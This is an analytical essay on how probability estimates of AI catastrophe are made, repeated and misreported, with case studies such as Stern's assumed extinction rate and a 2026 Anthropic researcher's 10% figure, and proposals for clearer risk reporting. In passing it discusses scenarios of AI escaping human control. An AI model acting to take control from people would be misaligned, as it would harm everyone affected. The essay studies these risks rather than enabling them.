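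Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. In one experiment they replaced scores of 25/100 and 75/100 with 23/92 and 51/68, the same proportions in a form that is harder to compare, and the effect weakened. Precision does not seem to be the main cause, because the effect persisted when people saw a range of prices instead of a single price. People gave a feature more weight in their choice when it was a number but did not say it was more important, so they apparently did not believe it deserved the extra weight.

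If this also applies to policy, it supports Cremer and Kemp's conclusion for a different reason from theirs. Suppose a minister reads that restricting AI would cut a 10% risk to 9% and would also mean "some loss of freedom". The loss of freedom is harder to compare than the probability, so the minister may give it too little weight, even without thinking that the 10% is good science. Adding a range to the probability would probably not correct this.

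Numbers can also bias the same decision in the other direction. AI companies can state their revenue in dollars and the time their products save in hours. If people who fear a catastrophe described it without numbers, ministers might give it too little weight against those quantified benefits, for the reason that Chang and colleagues describe.

The experiments also involved simple choices in which both features had a known scale. Someone weighing extinction against liberty has no such scale for either loss and may think about the choice for years. Thinking for that long could weaken the effect, or it could lead people to rely on the one part of the problem they can calculate.

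### An informal test with AI

Only one of these tests concerned AI catastrophe, and it varied the arguments instead of the format. Two people had written up arguments about AI risk for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and they tested these arguments on about 570 Americans in four informal polls. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one argument and estimated the probability again.

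In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human failings, such as people using powerful tools badly or events moving too fast, while the appeal to expert opinion did worst.

This result doesn't show that experts' figures fail to persuade the public. In the argument, participants were told that experts put the risk at around 5%, but the participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Many of those who took the experts seriously would therefore have had to lower their estimates, so the poll can't show whether people ignored the experts or listened to them.

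Other results also suggest caution about what participants meant by their answers. The pollsters included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to the production of music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, even though it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, possibly because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

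## How the figures are used in public, and what that does to the field's standing

Participants in an experiment read a figure exactly as the researcher wrote it, but most people who see a risk estimate in the news read a version that a campaigner, journalist or politician has shortened. The shortened version often leaves out the period it covers, the exact harm or the fact that the figure is a guess.

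### An assumption that became an estimate

The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on climate change, needed a rate for discounting future benefits. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the review, rejected the idea that people's wellbeing matters less merely because they live later. He discounted future wellbeing only because there might be nobody left to enjoy it. He assumed that humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, so wellbeing $t$ years from now counted for $0.999^t$ as much as wellbeing today. Wellbeing a century away still counted for about 90% as much, which gave climate damage to later generations a lot of weight.

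The same assumption of a 0.1% chance of extinction each year implies a 9.5% chance within a century, since $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$. Stern didn't present this as a finding about asteroids, wars or diseases. It would be an odd forecast, because at that constant rate humanity would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, about as long as people have already been farming.

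Bostrom cited the 9.5% in 2013 as a figure for extinction. Its annual equivalent, 0.1%, reached a much wider audience three years later through *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the non-profit Global Challenges Foundation. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces the figure from that report into the press. Sandman, who advises organisations on how to talk about risk, was answering a journalist's question.

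By his account, the main text of the report was technically accurate, because Stern had "suggested" a 0.1% chance. But a full-page highlighted quotation in the report called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, extinction was over five times as great a danger to a typical person as a car crash. That ratio was cautious, if anything, since about one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, which would make it about nine. But the report was comparing an assumed risk of extinction with a car-crash risk based on counted deaths.

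Robinson Meyer reported the comparison in The Atlantic, and his original text survives in Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, a repost by a Lebanese news site. Meyer wrote that Stern had estimated the annual risk and that the Global Challenges Foundation "estimates" a 9.5% chance within a hundred years. A reader would naturally think that two organisations had each studied the question, when the second figure is only the first one compounded. A few days later Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes*, repeated both numbers in the business magazine Fortune. (He also converted a one in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash to 1.2%. It is 0.8%.)

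| Where the 0.1% appeared | Wording |
|---|---|
| Stern Review | An assumption for setting a discount rate |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, main text | Stern "suggested" it |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, highlighted quotation | "If this estimate is correct" |
| The Atlantic, 29 April 2016 | Stern "estimated" it |
| Geier in Fortune, 4 May 2016 | The Stern Review "believe there is" such a chance |
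| The Atlantic, after its correction | "an economic modeling assumption" |

A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only postulated the number. By 10 May, eleven days after Meyer's article came out, the Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, had published an erratum that accepted the point and linked to the critic. The Atlantic had also corrected its text, but it gave the chance as .01, which is ten times too high. These corrections didn't help people who read copies such as Naharnet's repost, which still has the old wording. IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, published an essay that compares the risk of dying in a car accident with the probability "stipulated" by the Stern Review. "Stipulated" is the right word for an assumed number, but the comparison makes sense only if the number is a real estimate.

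Sandman thinks the report's main argument still holds. People wear seat belts although they probably won't crash, so they could also prepare for catastrophes that probably won't happen. He seems to be right, but that argument doesn't depend on the 0.1% figure that made the headlines. He also shows that the problem arises outside existential risk. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a program, which gave between 2 and 7.4 million deaths. Journalists widely reported this as the agency's prediction of how many people would die of bird flu.

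### One in six

When people repeated Stern's figure, they forgot that it was an assumption. When they repeat Ord's one in six, they tend to forget that it is the probability of an "existential catastrophe", not specifically of human extinction. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* makes this mistake, although the article is meant to discourage careless use of probability and gives Ord's own term in its second sentence. Academics make it too, as when a scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, describes *The Precipice* as an analysis of "risks to human extinction".

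More than half of Ord's one in six estimate of existential risk comes from AI, and his figure for AI includes futures in which people survive but lose control. The other risks in his table add up to about one in 15, and some of that also covers outcomes that people would survive. So his probability of extinction must be lower than one in six, but the table doesn't show how much lower.

The Australian politician Andrew Leigh also brought up the figure in a speech in Melbourne, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*. The article suggests that the number is so popular because a probability used in public argument does not have to be well calibrated as long as it has "the right sort of psychological impact". One in 100 might feel small enough to ignore, while one in three might cause panic or sound like raving.

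There is no evidence that Ord chose his number for its effect. But even if every forecaster is honest, people may prefer to repeat estimates that are alarming but not absurd. The public would then hear a biased selection of researchers' estimates.

### Above 10% within a decade

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that two employees of the AI developer Anthropic caused an online panic on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that got over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that studies how to keep Anthropic's models acting as people intend, publicly supported him. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally thought the chance was above 10% within the next decade.

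In his post, Hubinger states a shared belief without a number and gives a number only as his own. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* combines the two and attributes the result to an Anthropic safety researcher, omitting "I personally think". Axios kept "in his view", but listed his figure with others that measure different things. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% was for human extinction, while the 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was for things going "really, really badly". Scribner (2026) was more careful in an Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, warning that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

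Journalists and campaigners treated Hinton's doubts just as unevenly. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that the risk was between 10% and 20%, but also that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner quoted both remarks, while Axios reported the percentages and the Nobel Prize but left out the remark about guessing. Campaigners at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done something similar a year earlier in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which calls Hinton one of the three most cited living AI scientists, then quotes him giving a 10% chance within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of "more than 50%". The two figures need not conflict, because the second has no deadline, but readers who take them for scientific results may wonder how one scientist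 got both.

Axios compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside an AI company, 10% can mean that nobody knows, but people outside hear a warning from the person responsible for safety. The comparison is misleading in one way, because passengers would assume that Boeing had test data. But they would be right to worry even if the figure were only a guess, because the person in charge of safety couldn't rule out a disaster.

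### Whether the percentage implied an expertise nobody has

Several writers object to the number more than to the warning. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and writes that when a well-known expert gives a figure, people are trusting "the source, not the method". Gold (2026), a software engineer, says in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Gold thinks an expert on this question would need broad experience of fields such as biology, infrastructure and government.

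They are right about the percentage. Hubinger's job gives him unusual knowledge of how AI models behave and how well people can control them, but he has no tested way to turn that knowledge into a probability that everyone dies. According to Axios, he also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He is an expert on that subject, and the statement is at least as worrying as the percentage and much better supported.

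Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Gold notes that Hubinger only finished university in 2019. But if nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, another thirty years of work would not have made him an expert on it. Hinton has had a far longer career and calls such estimates gut feeling. Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That proves very little, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

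Critics can also be imprecise. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. She defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, but her table of examples includes Amodei's 10–25%, which Scribner describes as the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that some predictions are only small talk, while others are meant to attract attention or improve a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, for example, heavily advertised the forecasts that had turned out well. Harford calls the exchange of p(doom) estimates a "ritual", and a heading in Shendruk's article reads "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". Both phrases suggest that people give a number partly to show that they belong. That is plausible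 in a small community, but neither writer has evidence that it makes the numbers higher.

Harford has a better objection, which would apply even to a sincere and accurate forecaster. A large mainframe maker once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been exactly right and still no help to the company. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the true p(doom) would not know what to regulate. This objection is strong against a single figure like Hubinger's, but weaker against an estimate like Carlsmith's, which sets out the steps that lead to the catastrophe.

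Harford prefers the approach of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would have killed more than a billion people by 2050, so anyone who accepts the 5% has to reject Hubinger's figure. But the AI forecasters have no record of predicting catastrophes of that size, and Harford offers their numbers only "for what it's worth".

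### How defenders answered

Some defenders agree that nobody has the expertise but draw the opposite conclusion. Gowers, who joined the panel of Tsimerman's institute "not because I am an expert", used to worry more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. Because the stakes are so high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. His argument is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't support 10% in particular and would be equally good if Hubinger had given no number.

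Others answered sceptics by attacking the way they had argued. The psychologist Steven Pinker had published an open letter with reasons to think that AI might not be so dangerous, and had declined a public debate with Scott Alexander because he thought in-person debates were confrontational and bad for finding the truth. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed about debates but said he had never proposed this one to find the truth. He joked that he had proposed it because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and Californian law forbids challenging people to duels. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, then returned to the subject at length, distinguishing AI safety from AI doom. People who had hoped to learn whether 10% was reasonable were now also reading about whether Pinker had behaved well.

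The charge of commercial hype does not fit these warnings well. Axios reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post either as a terrible blunder or as "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Those two readings are hard to reconcile. A company might gain from the impression that its product is immensely powerful, but the post says the company has no plan for controlling the product, which would be an odd way to advertise it. The marketing explanation also fits Coxon and Hinton poorly, since Coxon was leaving Anthropic and Hinton had left Google in 2023.

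### What the attention cost

People who warn about AI have gained political influence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology and are critical of this influence, give examples. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, and in 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of the danger, to chair a working group on its code of practice. After Hubinger's post, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was bringing senators together for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

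It is less clear that the figures won this attention. The European Commission's president repeated a warning from a one-sentence statement in which the Center for AI Safety called for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, without giving a probability. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up a book with the same title in Congress in January 2026. That title contains no number either. Hubinger's percentage did help make news, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of his job and Coxon's resignation.

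The figures are also easy for critics to attack. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They call the probabilities "technologies of distance", an idea they take from work on quantification like Porter's, and argue that numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn the people who use them into "experts". Cremer and Kemp made the same complaint, and neither paper tested it on readers. The experiments that come closest to testing it had mixed results. But even if numbers don't impress the public, a review like this can affect the field's reputation, because other academics may conclude from it that the papers are weak.

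They also describe how readers can treat a figure as an instruction. If a researcher claims that a measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage, readers are likely to see this as a reason to adopt it, even though the researcher hasn't mentioned what it would cost or who would pay.

Some of the damage to the field's standing comes from within it. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Cremer complains that colleagues put an "unbelievably high" burden of proof on their paper, compared with papers closer to orthodox views. She gives the example of differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones), which she says the field adopted with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. This is her side of a dispute, but if she is right, outsiders have less reason to trust a consensus among the field's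 researchers, including one about probabilities.

### Numbers or words

Gold thinks it is reasonable to raise concerns about AI in public and explain how things could go wrong, but "wildly irresponsible" to give a percentage with no evidence behind it. Ord had said that it would be almost irresponsible to write a book on existential risk without giving numbers. So people who want to warn about a catastrophe seem to face criticism either way, for false precision if they use a number and for vagueness if they use only words.

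Harford objects to p(doom), but in the same article he praises Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, for noticing that experts often make vague predictions and are rarely held to account. The warning "The economy of Ruritania may soon be facing a currency crisis" sounds authoritative, but nobody can check it without knowing what counts as a crisis and how long "soon" is. Warnings about AI have the same problem. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better safeguards, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die". He avoids a made-up percentage, but a reader can't tell whether "could" means a chance of one in 20 or nine in 10.

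The charge of false precision doesn't really fit Hubinger's post, since "above 10%" covers everything up to certainty. The problem is the lower limit. It excludes the AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even though those estimates cover the period to 2100 and Hubinger's covers only ten years. His post gives no reason for ruling them out. Hubinger needed to explain why the risk could not be 1%, and he could not have done that by rounding the number, widening the range or replacing it with "a serious chance".

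Part of the double bind comes from expecting one short sentence to make a prediction checkable and also explain the reasons behind it. A forecaster who wants others to check a prediction needs to give a number, a definition and a date, but people who have to decide whether to take a danger seriously also need to know why somebody thinks it is real. A forecaster who gave both could satisfy Gold and Tetlock, but all of that would rarely fit in a headline or a social media post.

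### What critics refute by finding values in a figure

When critics show that a value judgement helped to produce a figure, they refute the claim that the figure is neutral. How much this weakens the warning depends on how the value judgement affected the figure. Ord's total depends on his view of which futures count as catastrophes, so someone who rejects that view has a reason to change the number. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans, and people with very different morals can agree on what counts as that outcome. How much he cares about preventing it has no bearing on how likely it is.

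People who distrust the doctor can read the studies, but there are no comparable studies for p(doom). People therefore have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement, and it is reasonable to ask what might have biased it. If they find that it was biased, they lose a reason to believe that the risk is above 10%, but that doesn't give them a reason to believe that it is below 1%. It also doesn't change how good the arguments about how a catastrophe might happen are.

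Values may also explain less of the disagreement about AI than critics suppose. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to separate the conclusions and premises in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and evaluations of what is desirable. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs.

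The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about such things as how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about AI companions. One guest did not dispute that a chatbot had reduced people's loneliness, but questioned whether comfort from a machine was the kind of good anyone should measure.

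This suggests that showing a p(doom) is value-laden will not settle much of the dispute about whether AI is dangerous. But the results come from one podcast, and they are more about how serious people think the risk is than about what they would give up to reduce it. The speakers also left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts, so the language models had to infer many of the values. A value that both sides share, such as the badness of extinction, doesn't show up as a disagreement. The same guests might have disagreed much more about values if the host had asked them whether to accept a ten-year moratorium.

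Claims that the risk is negligible should meet the same tests as claims that it is high. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* explains that there is no basis for calling Ord's numbers well calibrated, but also ranks extinction from AI "much lower", a judgment based on no more observations of such an extinction than Ord's. Bareis and colleagues describe a paper speculating that language-based AI agents could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. That figure is more exact than Hubinger's, and readers have just as much reason to ask where it came from.

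Sceptics also make value judgements. Shendruk says that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. Her evidence for present harms is far better than anyone's evidence for extinction. But to conclude that present harms deserve the attention instead, she also has to show that people who worry about extinction give less attention to other harms, and to judge how to weigh a definite harm to some people against a possible harm to everyone. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun, who has founded an AI company, would presumably lose money if governments became alarmed about AI, but that doesn't make him wrong any more than Anthropic's share sale makes Hubinger wrong.

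According to Scribner, LeCun says that any p(doom) is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is also a claim about probability, and he has no more observed AI catastrophes to base it on than anyone else. It sets no upper limit on the risk without an estimate of how likely a nuclear holocaust is, though it sounds reassuring.

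## Ways of reporting risk that keep the value judgements visible

Someone who says only that a risk is "10%" leaves out where the figure came from, how widely experts disagree about it and which moral views turn it into a recommendation. Environmental agencies, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had similar trouble and tried several ways of reporting what is missing. Most of these methods make the estimate clearer but do much less to show the value judgements.

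### Grading each number

*The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) sets out a notation with five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains the parts in its guidance on uncertainty. The numeral is the figure itself, the unit is what it measures and the spread is its margin of error. The assessment is a judgement of reliability, for example that a figure is optimistic or pessimistic. The pedigree describes how people produced the number, and experts grade it from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria.

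Ord could have used the unit to say that his figures include outcomes that people survive. Martin Hellman, who kept his estimate of nuclear war low so as not to seem alarmist, could have written "optimistic" under assessment. The pedigree would have set Ord's asteroid entry apart from his AI entry. PBL's example criteria are for measurements of emissions, but a rough attempt to apply them might look like this:

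| Criterion | A ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth | AI causes an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the evidence measures the thing in question | 3 | 1 |
| Observations behind the figure | 3 | 1 |
| Reliability of the method | 4 | 1 |
| Checks against independent data | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 13 | 3 |

Another person might give the AI figure a 5, but hardly anyone would give it a 13.

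PBL also recommends plotting each input's pedigree against its effect on the result, which shows where better knowledge would help most. In Ord's calculation for AI, the chance that people lose control has a worse pedigree than the chance that superhuman AI arrives, and also affects the result more, so better knowledge of the chance of losing control would help most.

The grades take time to produce, and the experts who give them may share the same biases if the field is small. PBL suggests displaying the lowest and highest grades instead of an average, so that disagreement stays visible. But a total such as 13 out of 16 can look more scientific than it is. PBL explains how to produce and display the grades but doesn't report any test of whether they help readers make better decisions. Also, none of the five parts is meant for the moral premises.

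### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates the probability of an outcome from the quality of the grounds for it. Lead authors should rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then use these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They should give a likelihood only if confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report just those ratings, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

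A scientist who followed these rules could not publish a p(doom) as a likelihood. This prevents false precision, but it leaves the reader without a number to compare with other dangers. Mastrandrea and colleagues also make two suggestions that forecasters could adopt while still giving numbers. Group members should write down their estimates before discussing them, and authors should consider stating both sides of a probability, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react differently to each.

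Readers often misunderstand the panel's vocabulary. Members of the public in 24 countries took its likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, though they did better when the numerical range appeared beside the word. The wording can also affect whether readers think scientists agree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average. But 48% of those who read that a scientist had called a temperature rise "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another experiment, people inferred more agreement from "10–33%" than from "unlikely".

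So readers take a word from the likelihood scale as a clue about confidence, although the panel wanted to keep the two separate. They would happen to be right about AI, where experts do disagree, but wrong about asteroids, where astronomers agree that a catastrophic impact this century is extremely unlikely. The distinction does not seem too hard for people. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* reports that statements of confidence tend to make people think about what somebody knows, while statements of likelihood tend to make them think about chance.

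### Three reasons to be confident

"Low confidence" can still mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, separate the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information, meaning how much an estimate is likely to change with further study. In one of their national security examples, President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and the agency's deputy director said 60%. The deputy director explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. An average of the two figures would have hidden his reason for the lower figure. By the spring of 2011 the analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more, so Obama had little to gain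 by waiting.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security professionals. Each read descriptions of three proposals, such as a raid to free hostages, and then answered four questions. The descriptions included randomly varied statements about probability and the three kinds of confidence, such as whether analysts had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence. Every kind of confidence affected the answers to at least two of the questions. Responsiveness had about twice as much effect on whether people wanted to gather more information as on any other answer. In a second study, 1,000 people with no special training made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time.

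The experiments show that people can use the distinctions, but not that they decide better as a result. For AI, a minister could at least use them to decide whether to wait. The evidence is unreliable and opinions vary widely. Few people changed their minds in months of argument at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so waiting for another round of debate would probably not help much, but experiments on whether people can control more capable systems might. A minister who hears only "low confidence" cannot tell whether to fund more debate or those experiments.

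### Ranges instead of one figure

A forecaster can also give a range instead of a single probability. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest that someone unsure how often an AI model gives inaccurate information could say "between 25% and 50%" instead of "40%". They could explain the range by saying that the outcome is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss. They would also grade the strength of the knowledge behind the range. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. It represents a state of belief in which the evidence doesn't favour any one figure within the range.

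Reporting a range instead of a single figure corrects false precision, and it can also expose a value judgement. Suppose a minister would act on a risk above 1%, and the forecaster puts the risk between 0.3% and 12%. Because 1% lies inside that range, the forecast doesn't settle what to do. A cautious minister might act because the risk could be above 1%, while another might wait until even the lowest figure was above 1%. When forecasters give only their best guess, they make this choice for the minister, perhaps without noticing.

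Somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. A forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by saying "between 0% and 100%", but that range is useless. Multiplying ranges also increases the ratio between their ends. If the chance that superhuman AI arrives is between 25% and 75%, and the chance that people then lose control is between 5% and 95%, the risk is between about 1% and 71%. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference to how uncertain readers thought a number was. Wilson and colleagues propose a standard report card for AI risks that includes both severity and uncertainty, but they say that researchers still need to test whether it helps.

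### Disclosing assumptions and interests

None of these formats shows who produced the figure or what they hoped it would achieve. In a manifesto published in *Nature* in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues called on modellers to test how much their results depend on their assumptions, to admit ignorance and to recognise that their interests and training shape their models. These practices would have helped readers of the dispute over influenza experiments, in which both sides had a stake in the answer.

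*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more detailed code for claims about AI safety. In a pilot check of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed remaining risks or limitations substantively, but none included an independent check of its central claim. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured records of uncertainty. Both samples are small, and Navaie graded the ten papers alone, but the results suggest that researchers are much more willing to admit doubt in general terms than to list their doubts so that others can examine them.

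Someone who publishes a p(doom) could state their definition, inputs, employer and preferred policy in a few lines. Disclosure is easy in such cases, though Navaie's code has to allow for commercial secrets and for details that would be dangerous to publish. The larger problem may be that critics cite the disclosures instead of making an argument. Disclosure also leaves out any values that people don't know they have.

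### Leaving the number out

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement avoided false precision by giving no probability. Hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve of this approach in one respect, since they accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insights into AI. The statement also avoids the question of which futures count as catastrophes by referring to extinction.

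But the statement still makes a value judgement. "Should be a global priority" is a moral and political conclusion, and the statement gives no premises for it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and cares about trillions of future people and someone who puts it at 50% and cares only about people now alive could both sign it, yet they might disagree about whether to ban superhuman AI or build it more carefully. The vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but it hid disagreements that numbers and stated premises would have revealed. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also suggests how seriously to take the danger, much as Rasmussen's comparison with hurricanes did for reactors.

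People who prefer to express risk in words rather than numbers often argue that precise probabilities could bias decision-makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that researchers have rarely tested this claim rigorously.

### Asking the public which risks are acceptable

The remedies so far change what experts say, but Cremer and Kemp also want to change who decides. Besides separating the study of extinction from its ethics, they propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on policies for reducing existential risk, and that a wider group of citizens then approve them. Involving citizens addresses a problem that better reporting can't correct, since experts could state their moral premises clearly and still impose them on everyone else.

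Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it, that diverse groups reason better, and that voters will block extreme measures. They doubt, for example, that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a very slightly better chance of a utopia in space. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended wide-ranging policies to cut emissions, as evidence that deliberation works.

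The evidence that diverse groups reason better is weaker than it looks. Cremer and Kemp cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse problem-solvers do better than a group of individually stronger ones. That model assumes everyone can recognise a better solution, but nobody can yet tell which estimate of the probability of extinction is better. The climate assemblies could rely on a large body of settled science, whereas an assembly on AI would have to hear from experts who disagree about the basic facts. Whoever chose the speakers could therefore strongly influence the outcome. Cremer and Kemp themselves note that people's answers about the value of future lives depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

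Deliberation is also slow, because organisers need time to recruit and inform an assembly, and AI systems may change a great deal before it reports. And a single national assembly could not represent the world's eight billion people.

These objections are much stronger against asking citizens for a probability than against asking them what they would accept. An assembly could decide how much money or liberty it would give up to reduce a risk of a given size, and leave specialists to estimate the risk. Citizens would need some technical knowledge to decide this, but they wouldn't need to know when superhuman AI will arrive. Their decision wouldn't go out of date whenever a company released a new model, because officials could compare each new estimate with the threshold citizens had set.

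### One claim, rewritten

Suppose an adviser tells a minister, "There is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, so it should be a global priority." The adviser has taken the 10% from Ord, whose century began in 2020, and by "global priority" means a $200 billion programme of safety research and inspections. The same advice could read:

| Part | What the adviser says |
|---|---|
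| Event | Before 2120, people create AI more capable than humanity and permanently lose control of their future. Everyone may die, or people may survive without control. |
| Estimate and range | My best guess is 10%: a 50% chance that such AI arrives, multiplied by a 20% chance that people then lose control. The second figure could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 95%, which gives a range of 2.5% to 47.5%. |
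| Basis | Both figures are personal judgements. Surveys of AI researchers inform the first, but no past cases or tested theory support the second. Experts disagree widely. |
| Moral premises | Losing control permanently would be as bad as the deaths of everyone alive at the time, about eight billion people. I don't count people who would have been born later. We should spend the money wherever it saves the most lives. |
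| Threshold for action | I assume the programme would prevent one in ten of these catastrophes. It is worth paying for if the risk is above 5%. |

The threshold comes from comparing the programme with malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $200 billion would save 40 million lives, if one ignores the practical limits on buying so many nets. If the risk is $p$, the programme saves the equivalent of $p \times 0.1 \times 8$ billion lives on average, so it does better than the nets when

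$$p > \frac{40 \text{ million}}{0.1 \times 8 \text{ billion}} = 5\%$$

The minister can now see that the adviser's best guess is above the threshold but part of the range is below it, and can also see which statements to dispute. A computer scientist who thinks AI will be easy to control can change the 20%. Someone who thinks people could live well under benevolent machines can accept the estimate and reject the first moral premise.

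The last moral premise matters most. Many governments will pay far more than $5,000 to save one of their own citizens. If the minister uses a standard of $1 million per life, the threshold falls by a factor of 200, from 5% to 0.025%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a relatively worried AI expert in the tournament (at the 75th percentile) and a relatively unworried superforecaster (at the 25th) gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least 100. So the choice between two ordinary ways of valuing a life, which the original sentence left out, can matter as much as a very large disagreement among forecasters.

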